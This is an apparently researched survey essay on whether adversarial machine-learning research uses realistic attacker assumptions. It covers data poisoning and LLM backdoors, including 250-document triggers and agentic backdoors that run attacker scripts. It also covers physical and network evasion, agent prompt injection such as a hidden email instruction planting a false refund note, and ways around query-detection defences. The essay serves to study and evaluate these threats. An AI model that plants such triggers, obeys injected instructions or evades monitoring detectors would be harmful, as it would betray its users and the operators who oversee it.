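Poisoning research has made especially generous assumptions about how much training data attackers can alter. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10% to 30%, and the rest altered less.

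Attackers can still reach a private dataset if the company collected the data from the open web. Among participants who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, about four in ten took at least some of it from public sources, and 17% took more than half.

To compare these figures with the papers, Grosse and colleagues treat the share of data from public sources as the share an attacker could alter, which exaggerates what an attacker can do. A company may take 60% of its data from the web, but an attacker who can edit one website can't edit all the others. So the assumption that attackers control 10% to 30% of the data is even less realistic for large web datasets than the survey implies. It may be reasonable for a small dataset built from users' reports or one labeled by a few contractors.

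### Sixty dollars' worth of expired addresses

For years, researchers studied what an attacker could do after altering a dataset and paid little attention to how the attacker would gain access to it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to gain that access and estimates what an attacker could do with them.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses are on domains that have expired, and anyone who buys one of these domains can choose what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, the smaller dataset, that is about 40,000 images.

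The team bought some of the domains and logged the requests, but served no images. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M, which made a newly trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The other method exploited the schedule on which Wikipedia saves copies of its articles for reuse. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before an article is copied would remain in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected blocks and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

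They searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired domains to poison images and found none. Six of the datasets they studied now come with digital fingerprints that let users detect altered images, so the 60-dollar figure applies to 2023. Harmless changes also alter a fingerprint, so checking for a match rejects some usable images. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

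### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers who studied poisoning at this stage usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption implies that an attacker needs more documents to poison them.

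Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to train the model to write nonsense whenever it saw the phrase.

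The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the attacker's share of the text was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

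The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of the larger dataset, which had 260 billion tokens, would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. In the experiment, 250 documents were enough, which is about 600 times fewer. Larger datasets also give the attacker more places to put those documents.

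In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the team taught a model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and additional training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

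The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage when the team poisoned fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The planted behaviour was more serious in this case, because the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. But fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach, because developers often collect it privately or buy it from contractors.

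Other kinds of damage may still depend on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text, and models the loss as a power of the poisoned share. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything may therefore need far more documents than one who wants to plant a response to one phrase.

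### Getting the documents in

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. An outsider has to publish them and hope that a developer collects them. Anthropic says that getting documents into the training data has always limited attackers more than the number of documents has.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of success for text posted in the comment sections of other people's websites. They took saved pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the filters that one open developer uses. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

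$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. But most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 times, if every site accepted the post. Many would not. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, and they warn that protection against bots could make their estimate too high. Advertisements, which they also tested, never reached the training text, because the crawler saves a page before the adverts load.

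Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed nonsense strings like those Souly and colleagues planted, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which provides the best evidence that a few documents are enough, may therefore be one of the easiest to remove.

### From nonsense to harmful commands

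Two studies from 2026 tested whether poisoned pretraining text still affects a model after clean fine-tuning, and they point in different directions.

Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over another, for instance Citroën over Renault. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised their largest model's preference for the chosen company from 52.5% to 71.5%. That model has 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model's preference was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%, which suggests that larger models recover better.

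Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the reverse with a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. None of the later training data was poisoned. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, which would let the attacker do almost anything the agent's permissions allowed.

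One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a computer at Anthropic. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. These figures count a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt would work less often. The other trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. It worked on 10.5% of requests with the largest model.

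Poisoned documents that showed example conversations had little effect, whereas those that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works, were far more effective. The two studies might disagree about model size because they used different poison, but they also used different behaviours, training methods and measures, so the reason is uncertain.

Hu and colleagues used many more documents than the 250 in the earlier study. By their figures, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the text, so the 0.1% in the main experiment was about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, again counting the best of 32 attempts, compared with 20.0% for the same version of the model with the full amount. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so neither number is precise. They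 didn't report testing the file-path trigger with so few documents.

These results can't yet tell us how many documents an attack on a commercial model would need, because it isn't known whether this behaviour depends on the number of documents or on their share of the training data. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 documents are still enough if the number matters, but the attacker needs 50 million if the share does. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, 50 million documents would take more than a billion comments. An attacker who owns websites could avoid the comment sections, but would still have to get past the filters.

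Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2023 study, the study of 250 documents and the study of agents, so the three aren't fully independent. They describe their experiments in enough detail for others to repeat, though few groups can afford to train so many models from scratch.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them has full knowledge of the model. An attacker can calculate gradients and test inputs on their own computer, with no query limit and no logs visible to the developer. To practise an attack, they then pay mostly for computing, which was cheap in the jailbreak experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues.

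The survey's 4.1% understates how often this matters, because participants described their project's finished model, and 48.1% had made theirs by fine-tuning somebody else's. Some of the original models were probably closed, since companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. But where the original was public, an attacker could study a model similar to the target without contacting the target's owner. A backdoor in the original could also spread to every product built on it, and 12 of the 32 backdoor papers studied this kind of reuse.

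*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* argues that research on model stealing has overlooked the advantage of starting from a public model trained on similar data, which may give the attacker a better copy than starting from nothing. Studies that report only the number of queries therefore leave out this advantage.

The attacker would still have to guess the parts that the company added, as with the shop's email agent. Some companies also keep secret how their products turn an input into numbers. Grosse and colleagues give this secrecy as an obstacle to attacking malware detectors.

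An attack that works on one model may not work on a closed model that the attacker has never seen. In the malware contest, most detectors caught the files that Kaspersky had tuned on its own models, but this is weak evidence about language models. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues measured how well attacks carry over from open language models to closed ones, because they trained all the models they attacked. However, the attacker in both poisoning studies didn't know the target's architecture, which shows that some attacks need little knowledge of the target.

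Researchers who attack a closed product should report which open model they developed the attacks on and what share of those attacks still worked on the product. They should also report how many queries they sent to the product to choose among the attacks, because a method that needs thousands of these queries still requires access to the product.

### Work that a language model can do

The phishing contest suggested that labour costs attackers more than queries do, and language models can now do some of that labour. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their poisoned documents. The model first listed 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields, then wrote each document on one of those topics in one of 50 styles, such as a forum answer or a manual page. At five minutes per document, a person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to cover all 500,000 possible combinations.

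The people on the team still devised the attack and built the training system they used to test it. Their decision to state the rule in prose made most of the difference. The study shows that a language model can do most of the writing for an attack like this one, but not that an agent could have invented the attack. The team published its code, which may reduce the skill the next attacker needs by more than the language model did. Souly and colleagues chose not to release anything that might help an attacker.

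Automated search can also keep the number of queries low. The search attack in Nasr and colleagues' tests often needed few enough queries for many of the systems in the 2023 survey, but it relied on feedback that those systems may not provide, and people still outperformed it. The evidence that automation makes an attacker's labour cheaper is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes the need for skill.

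### Which assumptions fit which systems

The table lists what a researcher can reasonably assume about an attacker in 2026, and which further assumptions need evidence about the particular system.

| System | Reasonable to assume | Needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A company's internal model | An insider or contractor who can alter some data | Any queries by outsiders |
| A closed model open to the public | Many queries, perhaps through several accounts | Knowledge of the weights or exact scores |
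| A product built on published weights | Full knowledge of the original model and unlimited practice | Knowledge of the company's filters and instructions |
| A language model trained on web text | Some planted documents in the raw data | Control of 0.1% of the data, or survival through filtering and later training |
| An agent that reads outside material | The ability to send it a few messages | A score or a clear response after each attempt |

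Full-knowledge tests are realistic for the third row, even by the standards of people who object to them in other cases. These tests cover only the model, so a company that builds on published weights also has to test the parts it added, which an attacker can't download.

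## Whether results from idealised tests hold for deployed systems

When researchers report that an attack works 90% of the time, the figure usually describes a model running on their own computer. On a deployed system the attacker also has to produce an input that can exist in the world, such as a file that runs or a pattern that a printer can print. The input then has to reach the model, the model has to get it wrong, and the mistake has to bring the attacker what they wanted. The chance of success on one attempt is

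$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{feasible}) \times P(\text{arrives}) \times P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{gain})$$

where each chance assumes that the steps before it went well. Most idealised tests measure only the chance of an error. If that is 90% and each of the other three is 50% (invented figures), the attack works 11% of the time.

A test can also understate the danger. The tester may use weaker attacks than a real attacker would, or stop sooner. An attack that works 11% of the time has about a 70% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts, provided nobody blocks the attacker after the first few.

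### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image on Facebook, with text that lures people into clicking a link. In research papers, the defence is usually a single content classifier, and the spammer can see at once whether it has blocked the post. On Facebook, the content classifier is the last of four layers of defence.

| Layer | What it checks | What a query-only attacker loses |
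|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a script or bot is acting | The ability to send many test posts in a short time |
| Access | Whether the account or permission is legitimate | A cheap supply of accounts |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like a normal user's, in its contacts, its mix of actions and its speed | The freedom to use an account only for testing |
| Application | Whether the content breaks the rules | Any content that the classifiers recognise |

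Many query-only attacks send a long series of slightly different inputs and watch how the answers change. The automation layer is meant to stop such repeated querying. A spammer who slows down and posts by hand still needs accounts, and an account that repeatedly posts the same picture doesn't look like a person's.

A blocked spammer also learns very little, because they usually can't tell which layer caught them. They may spend days altering an image when their account triggered the block. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or hold off on acting, and the same post can get different responses at different times. If one layer flags an account as suspicious but the evidence is too weak to block it, another can limit how many actions the account can take.

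All this describes how the system is designed but doesn't measure how many attacks each layer stops. The layers also do little against an attacker who doesn't need to practise on the live system. If a spammer prepares an image on a substitute model and posts it once from a hijacked account with a normal history, the content classifier is the main remaining defence. Facebook expects most violations that get this far to be small in scale and to come from real users. A test of the classifier alone is fairly realistic for those users, but it leaves out most of the difficulty for a spammer who wants to post ten thousand times.

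### A Jeep, a drone and printed patches

In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined an enemy trying to hide valuable equipment from US military software that scans camera footage, radar images and intercepted speech. They assumed that the enemy couldn't alter the data inside American computers, since anyone with that access could do more destructive things. The enemy therefore had to change physical objects or the signals themselves.

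For the camera test, the team used a drone to film a moving Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet. They computed colourful patches with full knowledge of the three detection models they were attacking. In digital tests, the models detected almost nothing. Printed patches still disrupted detection at low altitude, but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch, which rules out hiding a moving vehicle.

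They also tested how much an attacker has to know, using a simple image classifier that was 73% accurate on small photographs. An attacker with full knowledge reduced its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the training data nor the architecture, and had to build a substitute model, still reduced it to 18%. RAND's summary lists "high knowledge requirements" among the reasons such attacks are hard to carry out. This experiment gives that claim only modest support, because the attacker without this knowledge had to do more work but was not much less successful. The drone footage is much better evidence that physical conditions make attacks harder.

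In their report, Zhang and colleagues probably underestimate how long a patch could hide a vehicle. They say that even if the patch worked 99% of the time, the software would correctly identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. That matches one frame in 100 at 30 frames a second, and it assumes the failures are evenly spaced. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a patch that fools the model in one frame will probably fool it in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

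The radar results depended on whether the defender could retrain the model. In a simulation, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detection model's score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised the score back to 56%. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, from which an analyst can tell that something man-made is there.

In the speech tests, software had to recognise who was speaking in clips from 100 Mandarin speakers. The team compared a computed attack with three ordinary ways of degrading a recording.

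| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10% seriously harmed the system's performance, and listeners couldn't hear the difference. The comparison is a little unfair to the computed attack, which was designed to fool transcription software. But that attack requires full knowledge of the model and doesn't work reliably when the sound travels through the air, so an attacker would have good reason to choose ordinary methods such as lowering the sampling rate.

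The same test can also understate a danger. A developer who tried only the computed attack would have seen accuracy fall by 12 points and missed a 50-point fall from a change that anyone with audio software can make.

The RAND study covers attempts to hide things but not decoys, and it tested only a few combinations of model and attack. The team warned that attacks on speech were maturing quickly. They cited one that needs only queries and succeeded 70–100% of the time over the air, although researchers usually run such tests in a quiet room with the speaker next to the microphone. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) still cites the RAND study and the survey by Grosse and colleagues for the view that academic attacks may fail in real-world situations. It adds that someone who already has access to a system will often find ordinary hacking more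 practical than a mathematical attack on the model.

### Numbers that match no file or packet

An attacker who computes new pixel values can save them as a picture. Attacks on malware and network traffic detectors are harder because the model receives only a list of features that software extracts from the file or traffic. A researcher can change that list at will, but an attacker has to find a working file or real traffic that produces the changed list, and there may not be any.

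*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A detector's features might include the total number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. If there are 10 connections of 500 bytes each, the total has to be 5,000. An attack that changes the total to 4,700 without changing the other two features produces values that no real traffic could have.

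A change that an attacker can make to real traffic may still fail as an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026, draft) considers an attacker who lengthens one packet to alter the "maximum packet length" feature. The change has to survive the detector's later processing, and the traffic still has to do its malicious job. Outsiders can't see the detector's output, so they don't find out whether the change worked. The draft also reports that regular retraining on recent data can weaken gradient-based attacks, even if none of the new data is adversarial. An attack that works on a fixed copy of a detector may therefore fail against the deployed version after it is retrained.

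Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an organisation protects its intrusion detector more heavily than almost anything else on the network. An attacker who could reach it directly could also bypass the other defences, and would have little need for an adversarial example. They compared published attacks with what an outsider can know and change, and found that few matched a real environment, though those in recent papers were more realistic.

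Dyrmishi and colleagues found that tests with impossible inputs still have some use. Unrealistic examples are much faster to make. In their malware test, a realistic example took 45.3 seconds and an unrealistic one 0.002 seconds. They tested whether training a model on unrealistic examples protects it against realistic ones. The table shows robust accuracy against a realistic attack, rounded to whole numbers, for three botnet traffic datasets and three text datasets.

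| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| News articles | 16% | 17% | 26% |

Training on unrealistic botnet examples protected the detector completely, even though none of them described traffic that could occur. Training on unrealistic text helped far less, and using four times as many examples didn't make up the difference. Training on unrealistic malware examples gave little or no protection.

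Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing where each attack moves an input. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point exactly the same way. For botnets, the average similarity between realistic and unrealistic changes was between 0.88 and 0.97. For text, the directions were also similar, but the unrealistic examples clustered in a few areas while the realistic ones spread out, so the model never learned to handle many of the inputs it would face. For malware, the unrealistic changes pointed in different directions from the realistic ones and moved inputs a shorter distance. An unrealistic example can therefore be useful in training if it pushes the model towards the same mistakes as a realistic one.

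The perfect scores for botnets call for some caution. Examples in that test counted as realistic if they obeyed the known constraints, and nobody sent them over a network. The Rbot detector was also poor even on ordinary traffic, scoring about 64 on a scale where guessing scores 50.

The label "unrealistic" is questionable for the text attack that replaces letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The team counted this attack as unrealistic partly because a proofreading tool caught 87.4% of the successful examples, and counted attacks that swap words for synonyms as realistic. But spammers have been misspelling words for twenty years, and phishers have written "Passwrd" on live pages. Whether a misspelling is realistic depends on whether the deployed system corrects spelling before it classifies the text.

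Phishers also have to fool a person after they have fooled the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed 470 people screenshots of real and fake login pages. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among the genuine ones, and the other half saw phishing pages altered to evade a detector. Three of the four kinds of alteration made in the laboratory fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did. People noticed the fourth, added typos, significantly more often. They were also better at spotting pages by real phishers that had confused a commercial detector, so the changes that helped those pages evade detection may also have made them fool fewer people. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than they would be at home.

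The number of pages that get past the detector is therefore a fair guide to the danger for most of these alterations, but it overestimates the danger of typos.

### What simple tests of agents miss

Tests of language models more often underestimate the risk from attacks than overestimate it. One cause is the use of fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that an agent that resists stock injections may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

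A test that consists of one prompt and one reply will also miss attacks that take several steps. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an attack can spread. An agent retrieves text that changes its reasoning, which leads it to alter its stored notes or use a tool, and it later reads the result and acts on it. Suppose somebody emails the online shop's agent with a hidden instruction to record that a certain customer has already passed all refund checks. The agent writes a harmless-looking reply and saves the note. A week later that customer asks for a refund and gets it. A tester who looked only at the first reply would have concluded that the attack failed.

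Testing a model without its tools misses other faults. A standalone model can only produce text, so testing it can't show how much money an agent is able to refund, or that a coding agent may run a particular network command without approval. A researcher used one such command to get secret keys out of Claude Code.

Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security from 2022 to 2026, then examined 22 that tested attacks on an agent and had published their code, prompts or data. Most of the 22 tested a single agent and concentrated on attacks through its prompts, memory and tools. Fewer covered attacks that persist over a long period, spread among several agents, or exploit the people working with them. Few tested defences against attackers who adapt. The review also covers 11 benchmarks, but ten of them come from studies already in the review, so they don't provide much independent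 evidence. Baek and colleagues say that the gaps they found apply to the selected studies and may not hold for the whole field.

### Starting an injected task and finishing it

A tester has to decide when a prompt injection has succeeded. An agent may start to follow the planted instruction and then get lost, hit a permission limit or ask the user for approval. If *s* is the chance that it starts and *c* is the chance that it finishes once it has started, the attacker reaches the goal with probability

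$$P(\text{goal}) = s \times c$$

A benchmark that measures only how often an agent starts on an injected task will overstate the immediate danger from an agent that often fails to finish it. It can also show an improvement when attacks have become more successful. In an invented example, an old agent starts on 60% of injected tasks and finishes 20% of those, so the attacker succeeds 12% of the time. Its replacement resists better and starts on only 40%, but it is more capable and finishes 80% of those, so the attacker succeeds 32% of the time. A developer who measured only the first step would report a one-third fall in attacks even though the attacker's success rate had almost tripled.

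Measuring only how often agents complete the attacker's goal can be misleading. An agent may fail because it clicked the wrong button, a mistake the next version may not make. An unfinished attack can also do harm, such as when the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger before getting stuck. A useful test therefore reports how often agents attempt the attacker's goal, how often they complete it, and why the unfinished attempts stopped. If a permission limit stopped them, similar attempts should keep failing while that limit is in place.

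The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran and the web trials by Khodayari and colleagues reproduce different parts of a deployed agent's situation. In the contest, real people attacked simulated tasks, which gives a better idea of what a determined attacker might achieve. The web trials used real injections but tested models only on summarising, so they give a better idea of what a summarising tool encounters in ordinary use.

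In the web trials, some of the smaller models followed planted instructions much more often when they received a page as plain text. A tester who strips out the formatting for convenience could therefore overstate the danger several times over.

### Whether attacks get easier rules than defences

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) at IBM and Stony Brook University argue that the usual rules of attack research favour the attacker. They say that researchers who present a new attack may assume that the attacker has privileged access, can send unlimited queries and can get around any defence outside the model. The defender gets one chance to build a model and can't watch the logs, limit queries or close an account. Under these rules, a defence has to be almost perfect and part of the model. All 31 defences against evasion in a widely available IBM toolkit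 either change the model or filter its inputs.

They compare this with passwords. Anyone could break into an account with unlimited guesses, so websites lock the account after a few failed attempts, and people accept this as a legitimate defence.

Their main example is a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues about a hospital that uses a model to flag suspicious requests to see patients' files. A doctor or nurse who wants to look at a file without a good reason makes a series of other requests so that the improper one looks normal. This attacker has full knowledge of the model and knows either all or part of the hospital's access log.

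Eykholt and colleagues object that nurses don't run the hospital's security software. A nurse who asked for a copy of the model, or sent it thousands of queries, would attract attention. This seems right. Xu and colleagues reply that an attacker can work out a model's details by querying it, but that doesn't help a nurse who has no way to query it.

The other objection is that a doctor would know of far fewer than the required 30% of requests in the log. An average week in the data has 82,498 requests, and 30% of that is 24,749. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140 requests at one per patient. Each patient probably generates several requests, but even at ten per patient the doctor would know of 1,400, which is about 6% of the number needed.

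The results in the hospital paper only partly support the criticism. An attacker who knew only part of the log still hid the improper request 70% of the time, compared with 77% for one who knew all of it. The success rate of the covering requests fell much further, from 100% to 25%. A nurse might therefore hide the improper request but still be questioned by security staff about the covering requests. Even these figures assume that everything the attacker knows about the log is correct.

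Eykholt and colleagues also say that the attack would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the detector. This is less convincing, because someone who can copy a model can't necessarily switch off the alerts without a colleague noticing, and large organisations often divide these powers on purpose. The example supports their complaint about what the attacker knows, but it doesn't prove that an insider could never use such a method. A hospital would probably do better to start with an easier attack, in which a nurse waits until there is a plausible reason to open the file.

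Another experiment tested whether a detector could stop attacks on an already hardened image classifier. The detector remembers the last 50 inputs and raises an alarm when a new one looks very similar. Each attack method was run 100 times. Without the detector, a query-only attack always succeeded eventually, after an average of 72 queries. With it, the attack succeeded 13 times and the detector caught it 87 times.

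An attacker can get around the detector by sending harmless pictures between attempts. With 35 pictures between attempts, the number of successes rose to 23, and with longer gaps the attack succeeded almost every time. The undisturbed attack took about 15 rounds, so putting 50 harmless pictures between rounds would add roughly 700 queries, which would cost seven dollars at a cent each. The detector is therefore a serious obstacle only where queries are expensive or slow, or where each one carries a risk of getting caught. The attacker also has to guess how long the detector's memory is, and will probably set off the alarm by guessing too low. Guessing too high only adds queries.

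The detector did even better against an attacker with full knowledge, catching 93 out of 100 attempts. But this figure depends on the simulated attacker sending every draft to the defender, although an attacker with the weights could finish the work on their own computer and submit a single picture. Eykholt and colleagues accept that only a robust model helps against an input prepared in advance, and that an attacker could train a substitute model using harmless queries. Their detector therefore does almost nothing for a published model, though it protects a closed system that the attacker has to probe.

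Tests on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands produced no false alarms. But the images and commands came from standard datasets, which may not include things real customers do, such as resending a photograph after cropping it slightly.

### What a test must preserve

How closely a test has to copy the deployed system depends on what the tester wants to conclude. To estimate how often an attack would succeed, the tester has to start with something the attacker could make and deliver it by the route the attacker would use. For example, the tester has to put a printed patch in front of a camera or send modified traffic across a network. The attacker should get only the feedback that the real system gives. The test also has to continue until the attacker gets the money or data they want, or fails.

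Tests should also reproduce the defender's response. If a company would close an account after three suspicious emails, the attacker in the test should lose the account too, but be free to open another at the usual cost. If a company retrains its model every month, testers should repeat a successful attack on the next version before calling it a lasting threat. A test of an agent needs the same permissions, approval steps and stored notes as the product, and enough time for a planted note to take effect.

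A developer who only wants to choose between two defences doesn't need accurate success rates from an idealised test, as long as it ranks the defences correctly. The developer can check the ranking by running the idealised test on both defences, then a few hundred realistic attacks, and seeing whether the order stays the same. At the speed in the malware study, 1,000 realistic examples would take about thirteen hours to generate, compared with two seconds for unrealistic ones. That is too slow to repeat throughout training, but an overnight run is worthwhile to check whether the idealised test can be trusted.

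## How academic publishing rewards idealised settings

Researchers could run realistic tests more often than they do. Generating 1,000 working malware samples takes about thirteen hours of computing, which most research groups can manage. Critics think academic publishing discourages such tests, because researchers can write papers faster and with less risk of rejection if they use idealised settings. Researchers who use these settings answer that their experiments are good science, because they isolate a cause and other people can repeat them.

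In a conference talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) said that the field had produced more than 2,300 papers in six years, but that their tools often didn't translate to business needs. He drew on staged attacks against AI systems at Microsoft, his employer, where access control and permissions still did most to protect the models. He also criticised organisations for giving little thought to securing models outside dedicated security products.

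### The review of 88 papers

Anderson then joined Apruzzese and colleagues to measure what researchers did. They went through the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Two members independently read each of the 88, answered the same 12 questions about it and then discussed their answers.

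| What the researchers did | Share of the 88 papers | Change from 2019 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested only neural networks | 89% | – |
| Tested on images | 63% | Fell from over 75% to 50% |
| Tested a model on its own | Nearly 80% | Almost none |
| Tested a real system | 20% | No clear trend |
| Never mentioned cost | 27% | Fell from 30% to under 25% |
| Measured cost in some way | 57% | Rose from under 30% to over 60% |
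| Released their code | 51% | Rose from 25% to 65% |

The review counted real systems generously, including tests on very popular published models such as YOLO, which detects objects in images. Its own list contains 16 papers that tested real systems, or 18%, and only ten of those tested a closed product. None tested a system like Facebook's, whose users learn little or nothing about its decisions. The review also counted cost generously, treating researchers as having measured it if they counted queries or the accuracy lost to a defence. The few prices that researchers gave were for equipment or queries. One team priced the projectors it used to fool an object detector, some of which cost a few hundred dollars.

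The yearly figures are based on 23, 24 and 41 papers. The rise in code release, from about six of 23 papers to about 27 of 41, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the move away from images is less certain. The review also left out machine learning and computer vision conferences, which publish many attacks on image classifiers.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a single paper can legitimately test one neural network on a standard set of images, but they worry that when most researchers do so, hardly anyone studies the rest of the system.

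### Later counts

These figures are now out of date, and no later review covers the same questions. *Chasing Shadows* covers papers from 2023 and 2024, but nearly half of them are about using language models for security work, such as finding bugs, rather than about attacks on the models. Fifteen reviewers checked the papers for nine methodological flaws and found at least one in every paper.

One of these faults, which bears directly on realism, is testing one model and drawing conclusions about a very different one, such as testing an open Llama model and making claims about OpenAI's commercial GPT models. This appeared in more than 20% of the papers, as did descriptions too vague to show which version of a model the researchers had tested. The version matters because, in the reviewers' own experiments, it affected how well a model resisted jailbreaks. The researchers had discussed only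 15.7% of the faults the reviewers found in their papers.

The September 2026 review by Baek and colleagues allows a closer comparison, because all 22 studies in its main table attacked AI agents. Counting the table's labels for attacker knowledge gives 13 studies with black-box attackers, three with grey-box, five with white-box and one with both black-box and grey-box. The five white-box studies date from 2024 and 2025, while all six studies from 2026 assumed attackers with less knowledge. The assumed attackers have therefore become more like outsiders, though this may simply be because many of the newest agents run on closed models.

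The targets changed less. Sixteen of the studies tested single agents, mostly in environments that researchers had built to imitate email, banking or other tools. At least three studies involved commercial products, cloud services or live servers. Seven studies tested a defence, but Baek and colleagues don't count how many of those seven used adaptive attacks.

The review included only studies with some public code, prompts or data, so its 22 studies aren't evidence of whether researchers now share their work more often. They may also differ from studies with no public materials.

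### One label for many attackers

Attackers who share a label in that table can differ greatly. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and compared them by whether the attacker could send queries before the final attempt, what the attacker got back, and the quality and quantity of the data they already had. The black-box label covers both someone who sends malware to a stranger's computer, who may get no queries at all, and someone who has an encrypted copy of the model on their own machine, who can query it without limit.

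Most of the 164 attacks fell into a few combinations of answers. Researchers had paid little attention to systems that return scores for only the few most likely labels. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to this setting and beat the previous best result, but their attack still did worse than attacks that see only a single label. An attacker can ignore the extra scores, so they can't make the task harder, and the gap shows that researchers had neglected the setting.

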